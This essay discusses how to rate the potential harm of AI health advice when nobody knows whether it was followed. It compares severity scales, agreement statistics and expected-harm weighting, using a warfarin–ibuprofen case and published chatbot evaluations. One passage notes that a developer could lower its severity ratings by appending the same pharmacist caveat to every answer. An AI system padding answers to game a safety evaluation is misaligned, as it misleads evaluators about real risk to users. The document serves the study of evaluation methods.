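# Judging the harm of AI advice when nobody knows whether it was followed

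## The problem of rating harm without an outcome

A harm rating is a judgement, usually on a short scale, of how badly a mistake hurt someone or could have hurt them. Hospitals and researchers have rated medication errors this way for decades, and people who test AI systems now rate answers to health questions the same way. A hospital reviewer can often check the patient's notes to see what happened next, but a reviewer of an AI answer usually has only the conversation.

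In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had a second AI model judge the answers. The model scored each answer from 1 to 7 for the likelihood of harm, the severity of the potential harm and the adequacy of any safeguards, then gave it an overall safety score. Each conversation received the score of its worst answer, and roughly one in five was rated high-risk. They state that they observed only risk scores, not health outcomes, so it is unknown how many of those users were harmed.

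### From a wrong answer to an injury

Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a sore back and asks an AI assistant whether a ten-day course of ibuprofen is all right. The assistant says it is fine, but this is clearly a mistake, and paracetamol is the safer choice. In *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, Britain's National Health Service tells patients not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed, because the two together raise the chance of bleeding.

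The answer will injure this person only if they read it and take the tablets, nobody corrects the advice in time, and the ibuprofen then causes a bleed.

A reviewer can fairly assume that the person read the answer, though perhaps not to the end if it was long. But a conversation rarely shows whether they followed it, and even a reply like "thanks, I'll get some" only expresses an intention. The share of people who act on advice is called its uptake.

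Bad advice may be corrected after the conversation ends, when the reviewer can no longer see what happens. A pharmacist may ask about other medicines, a relative may know better, or the person may read the packet. The *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* from the FDA, the US drug regulator, includes a warning that the risk of stomach bleeding is higher for anyone taking a blood thinner.

At least the last step, from tablets to bleed, has population figures. Penner, Gavan and colleagues (2022), in *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk...*, used British health records to compare 3,177 patients on blood-thinning tablets who were also prescribed a painkiller in the same class as ibuprofen with 3,177 similar patients who were not. The rate of major bleeds was 45.06 per 1,000 person-years with the painkiller and 17.26 without it. If the risk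 is the same every day, about twelve in 10,000 people would have a major bleed during a ten-day course of the painkiller, compared with about five in 10,000 over ten days without it. These figures are rough for the invented case, since the patients took several different blood thinners and got their painkillers on prescription. But they suggest that nearly everyone who follows the bad advice will avoid a major bleed, and that about five of the twelve who have one would probably have bled anyway.

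It is also unclear what the person would have done without the assistant. They might have rung a pharmacist and bought paracetamol, or taken ibuprofen from the bathroom cabinet without asking anyone. The second possibility is plausible because *Safety relevant knowledge of orally anticoagulated patients without self-monitoring*, a survey of primary-care patients, found poor awareness of drug interactions, particularly with over-the-counter medicines. However, it did not measure how many people take ibuprofen regardless.

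The harm of advice is judged against what would have happened without it. On the counterfactual comparative account, a philosophical definition of harm, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula, which requires a default action for comparison. The default might be a placebo when judging a drug, or standard clinical practice when judging a negligent decision. In the warfarin case, the wrong answer carries the whole extra risk of bleeding if the default is a correct answer ("take paracetamol"), but it may have changed nothing if the default is silence and the person was about to take ibuprofen anyway.

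Their own example shows why outcome totals are not enough to judge harm. Half the patients with some disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. But half of the people killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. The second treatment therefore harms 10% of patients while the first harms none, a difference that a count of survivors does not show.

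A reviewer with only the text can establish that the answer contradicts standard guidance and that the worst plausible result is a fatal bleed. The reviewer has to guess the probability of most of the steps between the answer and the bleed, then multiply those guesses to estimate the probability of harm. If two reviewers agree on all the medicine but put the chance that the advice was followed at 20% and 80%, their estimates of the probability of harm will differ by a factor of four.

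The conversation may not even contain the information that makes the advice dangerous. If a user mentioned warfarin a month ago and today asks only about ibuprofen and a sore back, a reviewer of today's chat will see little wrong. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their judge rescore 5,657 of the conversations with a profile of the user drawn from earlier chats. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were no longer rated that way.

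### Terms for harm and error

Potential harm is the harm an error or piece of advice could cause, judged without knowing the outcome. Actual harm is harm that occurred and that somebody observed or recorded. The warfarin answer is potentially harmful as soon as the assistant gives it, but it causes actual harm only if the person bleeds and the answer contributed to the bleed.

The World Health Organization's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) tried to standardize related terms in patient safety. Under its definitions, the same mistake, such as a nurse connecting the wrong unit of blood, can lead to three kinds of incident. If the nurse notices before the infusion starts, it is a near miss, because the incident did not reach the patient. If the blood runs in but happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident. If the patient reacts and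 dies, it is a harmful incident.

Advice fits these categories a little awkwardly, because it is unclear what has to "reach" the patient. Suppose an AI wrongly recommends ibuprofen, and the person reads the packet and puts it back. This is a near miss if "reach" refers to the drug, but a no-harm incident if it refers to the advice. Reviewers who count near misses in AI advice need to say which meaning they use.

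The WHO framework also shows how much an outcome can change an event's classification. In its own example, a patient on warfarin gets up at night, slips and falls. If the patient has no discernible injury, the event is a no-harm incident of the type "patient accident". If staff find the patient unrousable on the floor the next morning, it is a harmful incident, probably of the type "clinical management", and the fall becomes a contributing factor.

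An error of commission is recommending something that should not be done, as in the ibuprofen answer. An error of omission is failing to recommend something that should be done. If the person had also mentioned black stools, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut, and the assistant had talked only about back exercises, failing to recommend a doctor's visit would be an omission. Omissions are easy to overlook because there is no wrong sentence to notice, but they are common. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had physicians rate possible actions in 100 consultation cases and then checked AI recommendations against the ratings. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. An omission also leads to injury in fewer steps, because the person doesn't have to act on any advice for the error to take effect.

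### A severity scale

Most rating schemes, including the many scales for medication errors, sort harm into a handful of ordered levels. WHO's has five:

- None: no symptoms, and no need for treatment.
- Mild: mild symptoms, with minimal or short-lived harm that calls for little or no intervention.
- Moderate: symptoms that call for intervention or a longer hospital stay, or that bring lasting harm or loss of function.
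- Severe: symptoms that call for life-saving or major treatment, shorten life expectancy or cause major lasting harm.
- Death: on the balance of probabilities, the incident caused the death or brought it forward in the short term.

This is an ordinal scale, which ranks the levels of harm without defining the distances between them. The step from none to mild is clearly not the same size as the step from severe to death. Anyone who wants to add errors up into one safety score has to assign numbers to these distances, known as severity weights.

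WHO wrote these levels for patients whose outcomes are known. A reviewer who applies them to potential harm has to imagine an outcome first. The worst result of the ibuprofen answer is death. If there is a major bleed, the typical result is probably a hospital admission, which would rate as moderate or severe. The most likely result for any one person is no harm. A reviewer asked "how harmful could this be?" could defensibly rate any of the three, so a form that doesn't specify which one to rate will collect a mixture.

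### Agreement and accuracy

When two reviewers rate the same answers, their reliability is the degree to which their ratings agree. The simplest measure, the percentage of answers they rate the same, overstates their reliability when harm is rare. For example, two reviewers rating 100 answers might both mark 5 as harmful and 85 as harmless, and disagree on the other 10, with each marking a different 5 of those as harmful. They agree on 90% of the answers. But each marks 10% as harmful, and two people doing that at random would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9).

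Kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen devised in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figure is low here because the reviewers agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged.

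A kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is commonly labelled "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, finds these labels too generous for health care and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. Kappa also assumes that reviewers guess independently at their usual rates, but trained reviewers may hardly guess at all. McHugh recommends reporting both kappa and percent agreement. On a five-level scale, plain kappa treats a disagreement between "none" and "death" the same as one between "none" and "mild", so many researchers use a weighted version that penalises wider gaps more.

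The usual measure of agreement for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For harm ratings, this is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between cases rather than from the reviewers or noise. If the cases contribute a variance of 3 and everything else contributes 1, the correlation is 0.75. Below 0.5, the unwanted variation is larger than the real differences. There are several versions of the measure, and they can give different values for the same ratings. If one reviewer is always exactly one point harsher than another, the "absolute agreement" version falls but the "consistency" version does not.

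Validity is the degree to which a rating matches what it is meant to measure, here the outcome. High reliability does not guarantee it. A panel that has learned to mark every warfarin interaction as severe will agree perfectly, but its ratings will still poorly predict which patients bleed. Researchers can test reliability quickly by adding a second reviewer, but to test validity they need to know what happened, and most reviews of AI advice lack that information.

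### Four views of what to rate

There are four main views of what a reviewer should put on the form:

- Rate severity if followed, meaning how bad the result would be if the person carries out the advice and nobody corrects it.
- Rate expected harm, meaning the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up.
- Count only actual harm, and only where a causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely it is that an exposure caused an injury, connects it to the advice.
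- Grade the advice against good practice and leave harm out of it.

The ibuprofen answer rates differently on each measure. Its severity if followed is rated as severe, or as death on the strictest reading. Its expected harm is small, because even if everyone followed it, there would be only seven or eight additional major bleeds per 10,000 courses. Its actual harm is zero if the person didn't take the ibuprofen, and unknown if nobody checked. The advice is wrong, and would be equally wrong if it usually caused only a mild stomach ache.

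Evaluations often combine a grade for the advice with a judgement of its consequences. Wu and colleagues had physicians rate the appropriateness of each action on a nine-point scale, and the distance from the middle also set the severity of harm. A 1 meant severe harm from taking the action, and a 9 meant severe harm from omitting it. They call harm ratings subjective and the attribution of severe harm noisy, and they counted an error as severe only when all three physicians agreed that it was. They also scored a hypothetical "Do Nothing" response, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system they tested. Even an AI system with many errors can therefore look like an improvement over doing nothing.

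The views differ on four questions, and there is evidence on each: whether independent reviewers give the same answer the same severity rating, whether that rating, if they do, matches what happens to patients, how often people follow advice, and what they would have done without it. Rating severity as if the advice were followed avoids the need to estimate uptake, but depends heavily on reviewers agreeing about an imagined injury. Rating expected harm requires a figure for uptake, which usually has to be borrowed from elsewhere. Counting actual harm requires follow-up and a judgement about whether the injury would have happened anyway. Grading the advice itself avoids most of these difficulties, but treats fatal and trivial mistakes alike.

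## First view: rate the harm as if the advice were followed

To rate severity if followed, a reviewer assumes that the user follows the advice and nobody intervenes. In the warfarin case, the reviewer assumes that someone on warfarin takes ibuprofen for ten days, and rates the harm the ibuprofen could cause. The chance that a pharmacist would have stepped in doesn't affect the rating.

### Why assume that people follow the advice?

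The main argument for assuming that everyone follows the advice is that severity then depends only on the advice. Suppose two AI assistants give the same ibuprofen answer, word for word, but nurses mostly use one assistant and the general public mostly uses the other. A count of injuries would probably make the nurses' assistant look safer, although the only difference is who was reading. Under the assumption, both answers get the same rating. The developer also gets no credit for its users' caution, which may fade as they come to trust the assistant.

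Hospital data show how much a count of actual harm can leave out. In *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, staff intercepted 329 of 341 erroneous prescriptions. Pharmacists and physicians judged that 81.4% of the intercepted errors would have had no impact on the patients, but that between four and eight would have been fatal. No record of actual harm includes those deaths, and the credit for preventing them belongs to the people who checked the prescriptions, not to those who wrote them.

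There is also a practical reason to rate harm this way, since researchers often don't know what a medication error did, either because they didn't follow the patients or because they stepped in to prevent the harm (Assunção-Costa, Pinto and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*). In that study, at a Brazilian teaching hospital, staff offered a 5 mg warfarin tablet to the wrong patient, and an observer intervened before the patient took it. The panel still rated the error as severe.

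Basil, Mohd Tahir and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, a study of five Malaysian intensive care units. Their observers had to interrupt potentially harmful errors, such as tenfold overdoses, but kept them in the data. Dropping them would have removed some of the most dangerous errors and made the wards look safer than they were.

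*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* used a panel to rate the potential severity of errors that clinicians made in a simulated emergency, with no real patient. Many AI evaluations also have no patient who could be harmed, because their test questions come from invented or reconstructed cases.

### How the scales moved from real harm to imagined harm

One of the most widely used scales for medication errors, the index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), classifies an error by the severity of its outcome. The current version, NCC MERP (2022), runs from A, where no error has happened yet, to I, where an error may have contributed to a death. The index was not designed to rate hypothetical harm, so a reviewer using it as written has to know what happened to the patient.

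Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, reworded the index for a study of intravenous drips in English hospitals. They wanted to rate the harm that would probably have followed if nobody had intercepted the error. The two versions compare as follows, in slightly shortened form:

| Category | NCC MERP index | Version by Blandford and colleagues |
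|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error | A1: discrepancy but no error; A2: could cause an error |
| B | Error did not reach the patient | Error is unlikely to reach the patient |
| C | Error reached the patient but did no harm | Error is unlikely to cause harm despite reaching the patient |
| D | Patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it | Patient would be likely to have needed more monitoring, or intervention to prevent harm |
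| E | Error may have contributed to temporary harm that needed intervention | Error would be likely to have caused temporary harm |
| F | Error may have contributed to temporary harm and a hospital admission or longer stay | Error would be likely to have caused temporary harm and a longer stay |
| G | Error may have contributed to permanent harm | Error would be likely to have contributed to permanent harm |
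| H | Patient needed intervention to sustain life | Patient would be likely to have needed intervention to sustain life |
| I | Error may have contributed to death | Error would be likely to have contributed to death |

The new wording changes both the tense and what is in doubt. In the original, "may have contributed" means that the patient has died and the reviewer isn't sure the error was responsible. In the reworded version, "would be likely to" expresses doubt about whether anyone would have died. The original category I arguably applies when a patient dies and there is a one in ten chance that the error was to blame, but the reworded category I does not apply to an error that has a one in ten chance of killing a patient.

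Category B also fits the new version badly, since it is for errors that are unlikely to reach the patient and the reviewer is supposed to imagine that nobody intercepts the error. *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, a study of intravenous feeding, was more consistent. Three senior neonatologists rated each error as if it had reached the patient, and they could choose only from categories C to I. That range seems right for AI advice too, since the answer is already on the user's screen. It also suits omissions. An error of omission does reach the patient, according to a note in the 2022 index, so an assistant that fails to recommend a doctor's visit could not receive a B in any case.

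Dean and Barber's 1999 method was designed for potential harm from the start and uses scores instead of categories. Four experienced health professionals each score the error from 0, for no potential consequences, to 10, for death. The mean of their scores is the severity index, which counts as minor below 3, moderate from 3 to 7 and severe above 7. Blandford and colleagues planned to use this method alongside their reworded index, and described it as more time-consuming but potentially more robust.

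Rating harm takes little time if the cases are short. Assunção-Costa and colleagues grouped 203 errors into 67 similar types and gave them to a physician, a nurse and two pharmacists, who took 50 minutes on average, or about 45 seconds per type. They rated 18 errors as minor, 168 as moderate and 17 as severe. A long AI conversation would take longer to judge than a one-line description of a wrong dose.

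The panel also needs to know what else to assume. Basil and colleagues told their panel that the error had reached the baby, that it happened only once, that the ward otherwise followed its standard procedures, and that the baby's other medicines could be disregarded unless the description mentioned them. These assumptions are sensible for a single dose on a ward, but some of them would badly mislead a panel rating the ibuprofen answer, because the person takes the tablets for ten days and the danger comes from combining them with the other medicine. Reviewers of AI advice therefore can't use a hospital form and its instructions unchanged.

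The Harm Associated with Medication Error Classification (HAMEC) dates from 2019 and was meant to replace dozens of inconsistent scales with one. It has separate versions for potential and actual harm. To rate potential harm, a panel assumes that the error went undetected and reached the patient. The panel rates the harm expected for patients in general if it knows nothing about the patient, but it can rate the harm expected for that particular patient if it knows their condition.

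This choice matters a lot when a chat leaves out part of the user's history. Two panels could both apply HAMEC correctly and still rate the ibuprofen answer very differently if only one had seen the earlier chat that mentioned warfarin.

### The likeliest outcome or the worst credible one

Even if the person is assumed to follow the advice and take the tablets, it is still uncertain whether the tablets would cause a bleed. Supporters of this view disagree about which outcome to rate. Some scales use the most likely outcome, while others use the worst credible outcome, meaning the worst result that a competent reviewer would consider realistic.

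The ibuprofen answer gets very different ratings under the two readings. The most likely outcome, no major bleed, would be a C on the reworded index, or a D if a doctor who found out would have ordered extra blood tests, and might score 1 or 2 on Dean and Barber's scale. The worst credible outcome, a fatal bleed, is an I on the index and a 10 on the scale.

A scale's wording doesn't always make clear which reading to use. Basil and colleagues gave their panel a version that reserved scores of 7 to 10 for errors that would "likely" cause life-threatening or lasting effects and "could" also result in death. A judge who focuses on "likely" will score the ibuprofen answer low, and one who focuses on "could" may score it high.

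Averaging the judges' scores hides their disagreement. If two judges rate the most likely outcome and give the answer a 1, and two rate the worst credible outcome and give it a 10, the mean is 5.5. The error goes into the table as moderate, although none of the four judges rated it that way.

Rating the most likely outcome describes what a typical patient would go through and keeps the top of the scale for errors that usually do serious damage. The worst credible outcome is hard to pin down. Almost any medicine can cause a fatal allergic reaction in rare cases, so a reviewer with a loose idea of "credible" could rate even correct advice to take paracetamol as potentially fatal.

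Most individual errors do no harm, as the chemotherapy reviewers found. If every rating reflects only the most likely outcome, most errors will receive the lowest ratings, including some that will eventually kill someone.

This problem is worse for an AI assistant, which may give the same wrong answer to many people. If 10,000 people on warfarin take ibuprofen for ten days on its advice, the most likely result is seven or eight additional major bleeds, and the chance of no additional bleeds is well under 1%. Yet the most likely outcome of any one of those conversations is no major bleed. For a widely used system, it therefore seems better to rate the worst credible outcome than the most likely one, provided that the form sets a limit on how rare a credible outcome can be.

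### Applying the method to AI answers

An early example for AI is a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reported in *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote 100 scenarios in which cancer patients message their doctor with a question, and then drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists assessed 26 drafts each. Two oncologists rated each of 56 drafts and one rated each of the rest, for a total of 156 assessments. The oncologists saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the situation wrong or failed to convey it.

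These ratings measure the harm that could result if a doctor sent the draft unedited, which is a strong assumption. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. A supporter of this view would answer that the edits reflect the clinicians' caution, so the model should get no credit for them. Editing may also be a weaker check than it seems, since Chen and colleagues found that the edited replies were much closer in content to the AI drafts than to replies the same doctors had written on their own.

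These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated the quality of draft replies to 51 messages on a five-point scale. Drafts from two later models averaged 4.27 and 4.39, while drafts from the tool built into Epic, a widely used patient records system, averaged 2.95. But the study didn't measure patient outcomes or establish that the later models' drafts were safe.

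When patients ask a chatbot directly, no doctor edits the reply, so it is more reasonable to assume that the advice goes uncorrected. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) covered 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 such questions. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. These models are also out of date, but the method allows a direct comparison because each chatbot answered the same questions and differences between their users could not affect the result.

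The most detailed use of the method is NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Its 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, reconstruct questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists also chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra detail in the medical history. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether a system's advice stays the same.

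To build the marking scheme, Wu and colleagues had eight AI models suggest good and bad actions for every case. They merged the resulting 17,278 suggestions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug, into 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then independently rated each option from 1 to 9.

The AI system under test writes a plan in its own words without seeing these options, and a second AI system matches the plan to the list. Recommending an option rated 1 to 3 is an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 to 9 is an error of omission. The potential harm is severe at 1 or 9, moderate at 2 or 8, and mild at 3 or 7. Options rated 4 to 6 are uncertain and have no harm rating. A severe harm rating drops to moderate if it isn't unanimous.

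If applied directly, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Wu and colleagues warn readers not to treat these figures, which are indicators for a selected set of cases, as the rate of harm in real clinics.

For omissions, the figures also assume that the doctor does everything in the plan and nothing else. The automatic grader often counts an action as missing when the plan implies it but doesn't state it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the error in such cases might be the doctor's, for treating the plan as complete. Most of the severe errors are omissions, so the headline rate depends largely on the assumption that the doctor adds nothing. This is plausible for a patient alone at home, but less so for the physicians who normally ask these questions.

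The 1 to 9 scale also combines two judgements, whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms and how severe the harm would be. These usually go together, but an unnecessary scan may be plainly inappropriate and still do little damage, so a physician has to choose between a 1 for how wrong it is and a 3 for how mild the harm is. Expected harm also depends on probability, which a rating of severity if the advice is followed is supposed to leave out. The ibuprofen answer could reasonably get a 1, a 2 or a 3, depending on which of these considerations the physician puts first.

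### The same idea in US device law

US regulators use a similar assumption for medical devices. The rule *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies if the device malfunctioned and hurt nobody, but would be likely to contribute to such harm if the malfunction happened again.

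Under FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), manufacturers don't have to estimate the chance that a malfunction will recur, because the agency presumes that it will. They must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause serious injury if it happened again, even if a nurse stepped in before it hurt the patient this time. The same applies to diagnostic devices, even though a wrong test result, like wrong advice, injures a patient only through what somebody does or fails to do because of it.

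Under one of the guidance's criteria, a malfunction is reportable if the chance that a recurrence would cause death or serious injury is "not remote". This is much closer to judging a malfunction by its worst credible outcome than by its most likely one. A manufacturer might have to report a fault that injures one patient in a hundred, even though each recurrence would most likely cause no injury.

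Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again, but this presumption can end. The manufacturer can ask to stop reporting if two years pass without another death or serious injury from the malfunction, or earlier if it has valid data showing that the chance of one is remote. AI developers could work under a similar arrangement, with reviewers assuming that users follow the advice until the developer supplies follow-up data showing how many do.

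The rule is simpler to apply than a benchmark, though, because it is used only to identify which malfunctions deserve a report and an investigation, not to rank devices by score. A false alarm therefore leads to some paperwork.

### When a rare catastrophe and a likely one get the same rating

The main objection to rating severity as if the advice were followed is that it can give a rare catastrophe and a likely one the same rating. If reviewers rate the worst credible outcome, the ibuprofen answer is rated as death, and so is advice to take an overdose that would kill most people who took it. A developer with time to fix only one couldn't tell from the ratings which to choose. Adding up the ratings makes this worse, because a system that gives ten answers like the ibuprofen one would look ten times as dangerous as a system that recommends the overdose once.

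The usual reply is that severity was meant to be only part of the assessment. If reviewers record severity alone, someone can multiply it by the probability that users follow the advice once there are better data. But nobody can separate out a guess about that probability once reviewers have mixed it into the rating, and the guess is likely to be the weakest part of the assessment.

This reply is good for the human steps but less convincing for the medical step, where there are often population figures, as there are for ibuprofen and blood thinners. Ignoring those figures leaves out some of the best evidence available. A reviewer could still assume that the person takes the tablets and write "major bleed, about twelve in 10,000 courses" next to the severity rating. The overdose would then look very different from the ibuprofen, and nobody would have to guess whether the user followed the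 advice.

A less familiar difficulty is deciding what counts as following advice that comes with a caveat. Suppose the assistant writes that ibuprofen is fine but the user should check with a pharmacist first. A user who does check will probably come to no harm, because the pharmacist will ask about other medicines, but one who takes the ibuprofen without checking runs the full risk. If reviewers give full credit for the caveat, a developer can lower its severity ratings by adding the same sentence to every answer, and will again get credit for its users' caution. It seems better to rate the recommendation without the caveat and score the caveat separately, much as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their AI judge do for the ChatGPT conversations.

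## Second view: weigh the harm by how likely it is

People who favour rating expected harm usually have a practical question in mind, which is what to fix first.

Hospitals face that question because their pharmacists can't check every patient's medicines every day. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Using pharmaceutical prioritisation tools to improve patient care* describes tools that direct pharmacists to the inpatients at higher risk of medication problems. Ranking patients by the worst possible outcome would be much less useful, since many take at least one medicine that could kill them at the wrong dose.

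A developer with a long list of bad answers has the same problem, because severity ratings alone don't show how often each answer will hurt people. This is the best argument for the second view, and it applies equally to a regulator with only a few inspectors.

### Two bad answers, ranked twice

The formula for expected harm is

Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, sᵢ is its severity weight, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. With advice, each probability is usually a product as well, of the chances of the steps between the answer and the injury.

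The table compares the warfarin answer with another bad answer, which tells someone to put vinegar on a rash. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity each answer can cause only one kind of harm.

| | Ibuprofen with warfarin | Vinegar on a rash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person follows the advice | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance that nobody corrects it | 0.8 | 1 |
| Chance of harm after that | 0.01 (serious bleed) | 0.3 (skin irritation) |
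| Probability of harm | 0.0024 | 0.27 |
| Severity weight | 24 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 0.058 | 0.27 |

If people follow both answers, the harm from the warfarin answer is 24 times as severe as the harm from the vinegar answer. But the warfarin answer's expected harm is about a fifth as large, so the two methods rank the answers in opposite orders.

Over 10,000 conversations of each kind, these numbers imply 24 serious bleeds and 2,700 irritated rashes. Some people will still want to prevent the bleeds first. That preference is reasonable, but it is an objection to the weights rather than the formula. It implies that one serious bleed should count for more than 112 times as much as one irritated rash. How to choose such weights is a separate problem.

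The invented 1% chance of a bleed is also high compared with the British health records, which suggested seven or eight additional major bleeds per 10,000 ten-day courses. Using that figure lowers the expected harm of the warfarin answer to about 0.004.

Expected harm is per conversation, so a developer also needs to know how often each question comes up. If people ask about ibuprofen and warfarin ten times as often as they ask about rashes, the warfarin answer does more expected harm in total, even though its expected harm per conversation is lower.

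### Asking judges for percentages

This approach requires someone to estimate how likely each level of harm is. Researchers tested whether health professionals could do this for medication errors. Their survey form, the University of Bath's *Scoring medication errors using a new system*, describes 50 errors in a line or two each. For each error, the judge scores it from 0 to 10 on Dean and Barber's scale, then divides 100% between five levels of harm: negligible, minor, moderate, major and catastrophic. The judges don't have the patients' full histories, so the form asks them to imagine a typical patient.

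The form gives two worked examples. Dispensing paracetamol that expired a week ago might have a 99% chance of negligible harm and a 1% chance of minor harm. Failing to respond to very high levels of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, might have a 25% chance of minor harm, 50% of moderate, 24.5% of major and 0.5% of catastrophic.

Thirty doctors, nurses and pharmacists took part in the study, whose results came out in January 2025. The judges took 49 minutes on average and left almost nothing blank, and 59% of them preferred the percentages. However, the new method performed only about as well as the old one. The two methods' average risk scores were nearly the same measure, with one set accounting for 99% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.99). For the 15 errors with a known outcome, both methods separated the outcome categories without any overlap. Both needed at least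 three judges to reach a generalizability coefficient of 0.8.

One explanation is that judges already fold likelihood into a severity score. On the older scale, 0 is for an error that "will have no effects" and 10 is for one that "would result in death". The instructions include nothing about likelihood. A judge who thinks an error would probably do nothing but could kill still has to choose one number, and any number in the middle is a compromise between the two. If most judges compromise this way, their "severity" scores are already rough estimates of expected harm.

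But the two methods could agree for other reasons. The form puts both on the same page, so a judge who has just chosen a 6 may pick percentages that fit it. The errors also vary widely in severity. In one, a patient gets one vitamin B tablet instead of two. In another, a patient keeps receiving warfarin for three days after a blood test led to an order to stop it. Almost any two sensible methods would rank those two errors in the same order.

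The ceiling of 10 may also matter, because asking for small probabilities makes little difference when the scale gives the worst outcomes so little weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the five levels count for 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points. The gentamicin error then scores about 5.0, and the half-percent chance of a catastrophe contributes just 0.05. If a catastrophe counted for 1,000 points instead, the score would roughly double.

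For AI advice, the bigger limitation is that the patients in these errors had already failed to get their medicine as intended. The judges were mostly estimating how likely a wrong dose was to cause injury, and how badly. They didn't have to guess whether a person would believe a chatbot or whether a pharmacist would step in. The R squared of 0.99 therefore doesn't show that severity if followed and expected harm would rank AI answers in the same order.

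### A chatbot's drug answers, with and without likelihood

Singhal and colleagues' 2023 work on Med-PaLM, a medical language model from Google, introduced an early set of questions for rating AI health answers. Raters judge the extent of possible harm and its likelihood on separate axes. Other researchers have reused these axes.

Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, applied them to Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In April 2023 they asked it ten common patient questions about each of 50 widely prescribed drugs. From the 500 answers they picked 20 that were inaccurate, incomplete or potentially dangerous, and seven experts in medication safety rated each one, which gave 140 ratings on each axis:

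| Extent of possible harm | Share of ratings | Likelihood of possible harm | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or severe harm | 22% | High | 3% |
| Mild or moderate harm | 42% | Medium | 29% |
| No harm | 36% | Low | 34% |
| | | No harm | 34% |

A headline writer can use the first axis to report that 22% of these answers could kill or severely harm a patient, or the second to report that 3% are highly likely to do any harm. Both figures describe the same 20 answers, which are among the worst of the 500 and don't represent the rest.

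The severity and likelihood ratings can be partly combined. About 31 of the 140 ratings were for death or severe harm, and only about four were for a high likelihood of harm. So at least about 27 of the 31 most severe ratings came from experts who did not think the harm was highly likely.

The analysis can't go much further because the experts gave one likelihood for each answer, not one for each level of harm. An answer that often causes nausea and very occasionally causes liver failure needs two probabilities. If an expert marks it "severe" and "medium", a reader can't tell whether the medium likelihood applies to the nausea or the liver failure. The Bath form avoids this by requiring a percentage for each level. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's AI judge also scored likelihood and severity separately, so its scores have the same ambiguity.

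The seven experts also agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that can handle many raters, was only about 0.2, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the difference between 22% and 3% is large enough that a good deal of noise would not erase it.

Chatbots have improved since 2023, but their answers can still be incomplete. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports that Copilot and Google's Gemini gave highly accurate but only moderately complete answers about cancer drugs. The likelihood that an omission will cause harm is particularly hard to judge because it depends on what else the patient has read or heard.

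### Putting a probability on harm that a pharmacist prevented

Hospital pharmacists estimate the probability of harm that never happened because they want to show that their work saves money. Nesbit et al. (2001), in *Implementation and pharmacoeconomic analysis of a clinical staff pharmacist practice model*, studied 4,959 interventions that pharmacists made in a year at a large academic medical center. They estimated that the pharmacists had avoided $488,436 in costs from adverse drug events (injuries from medicines).

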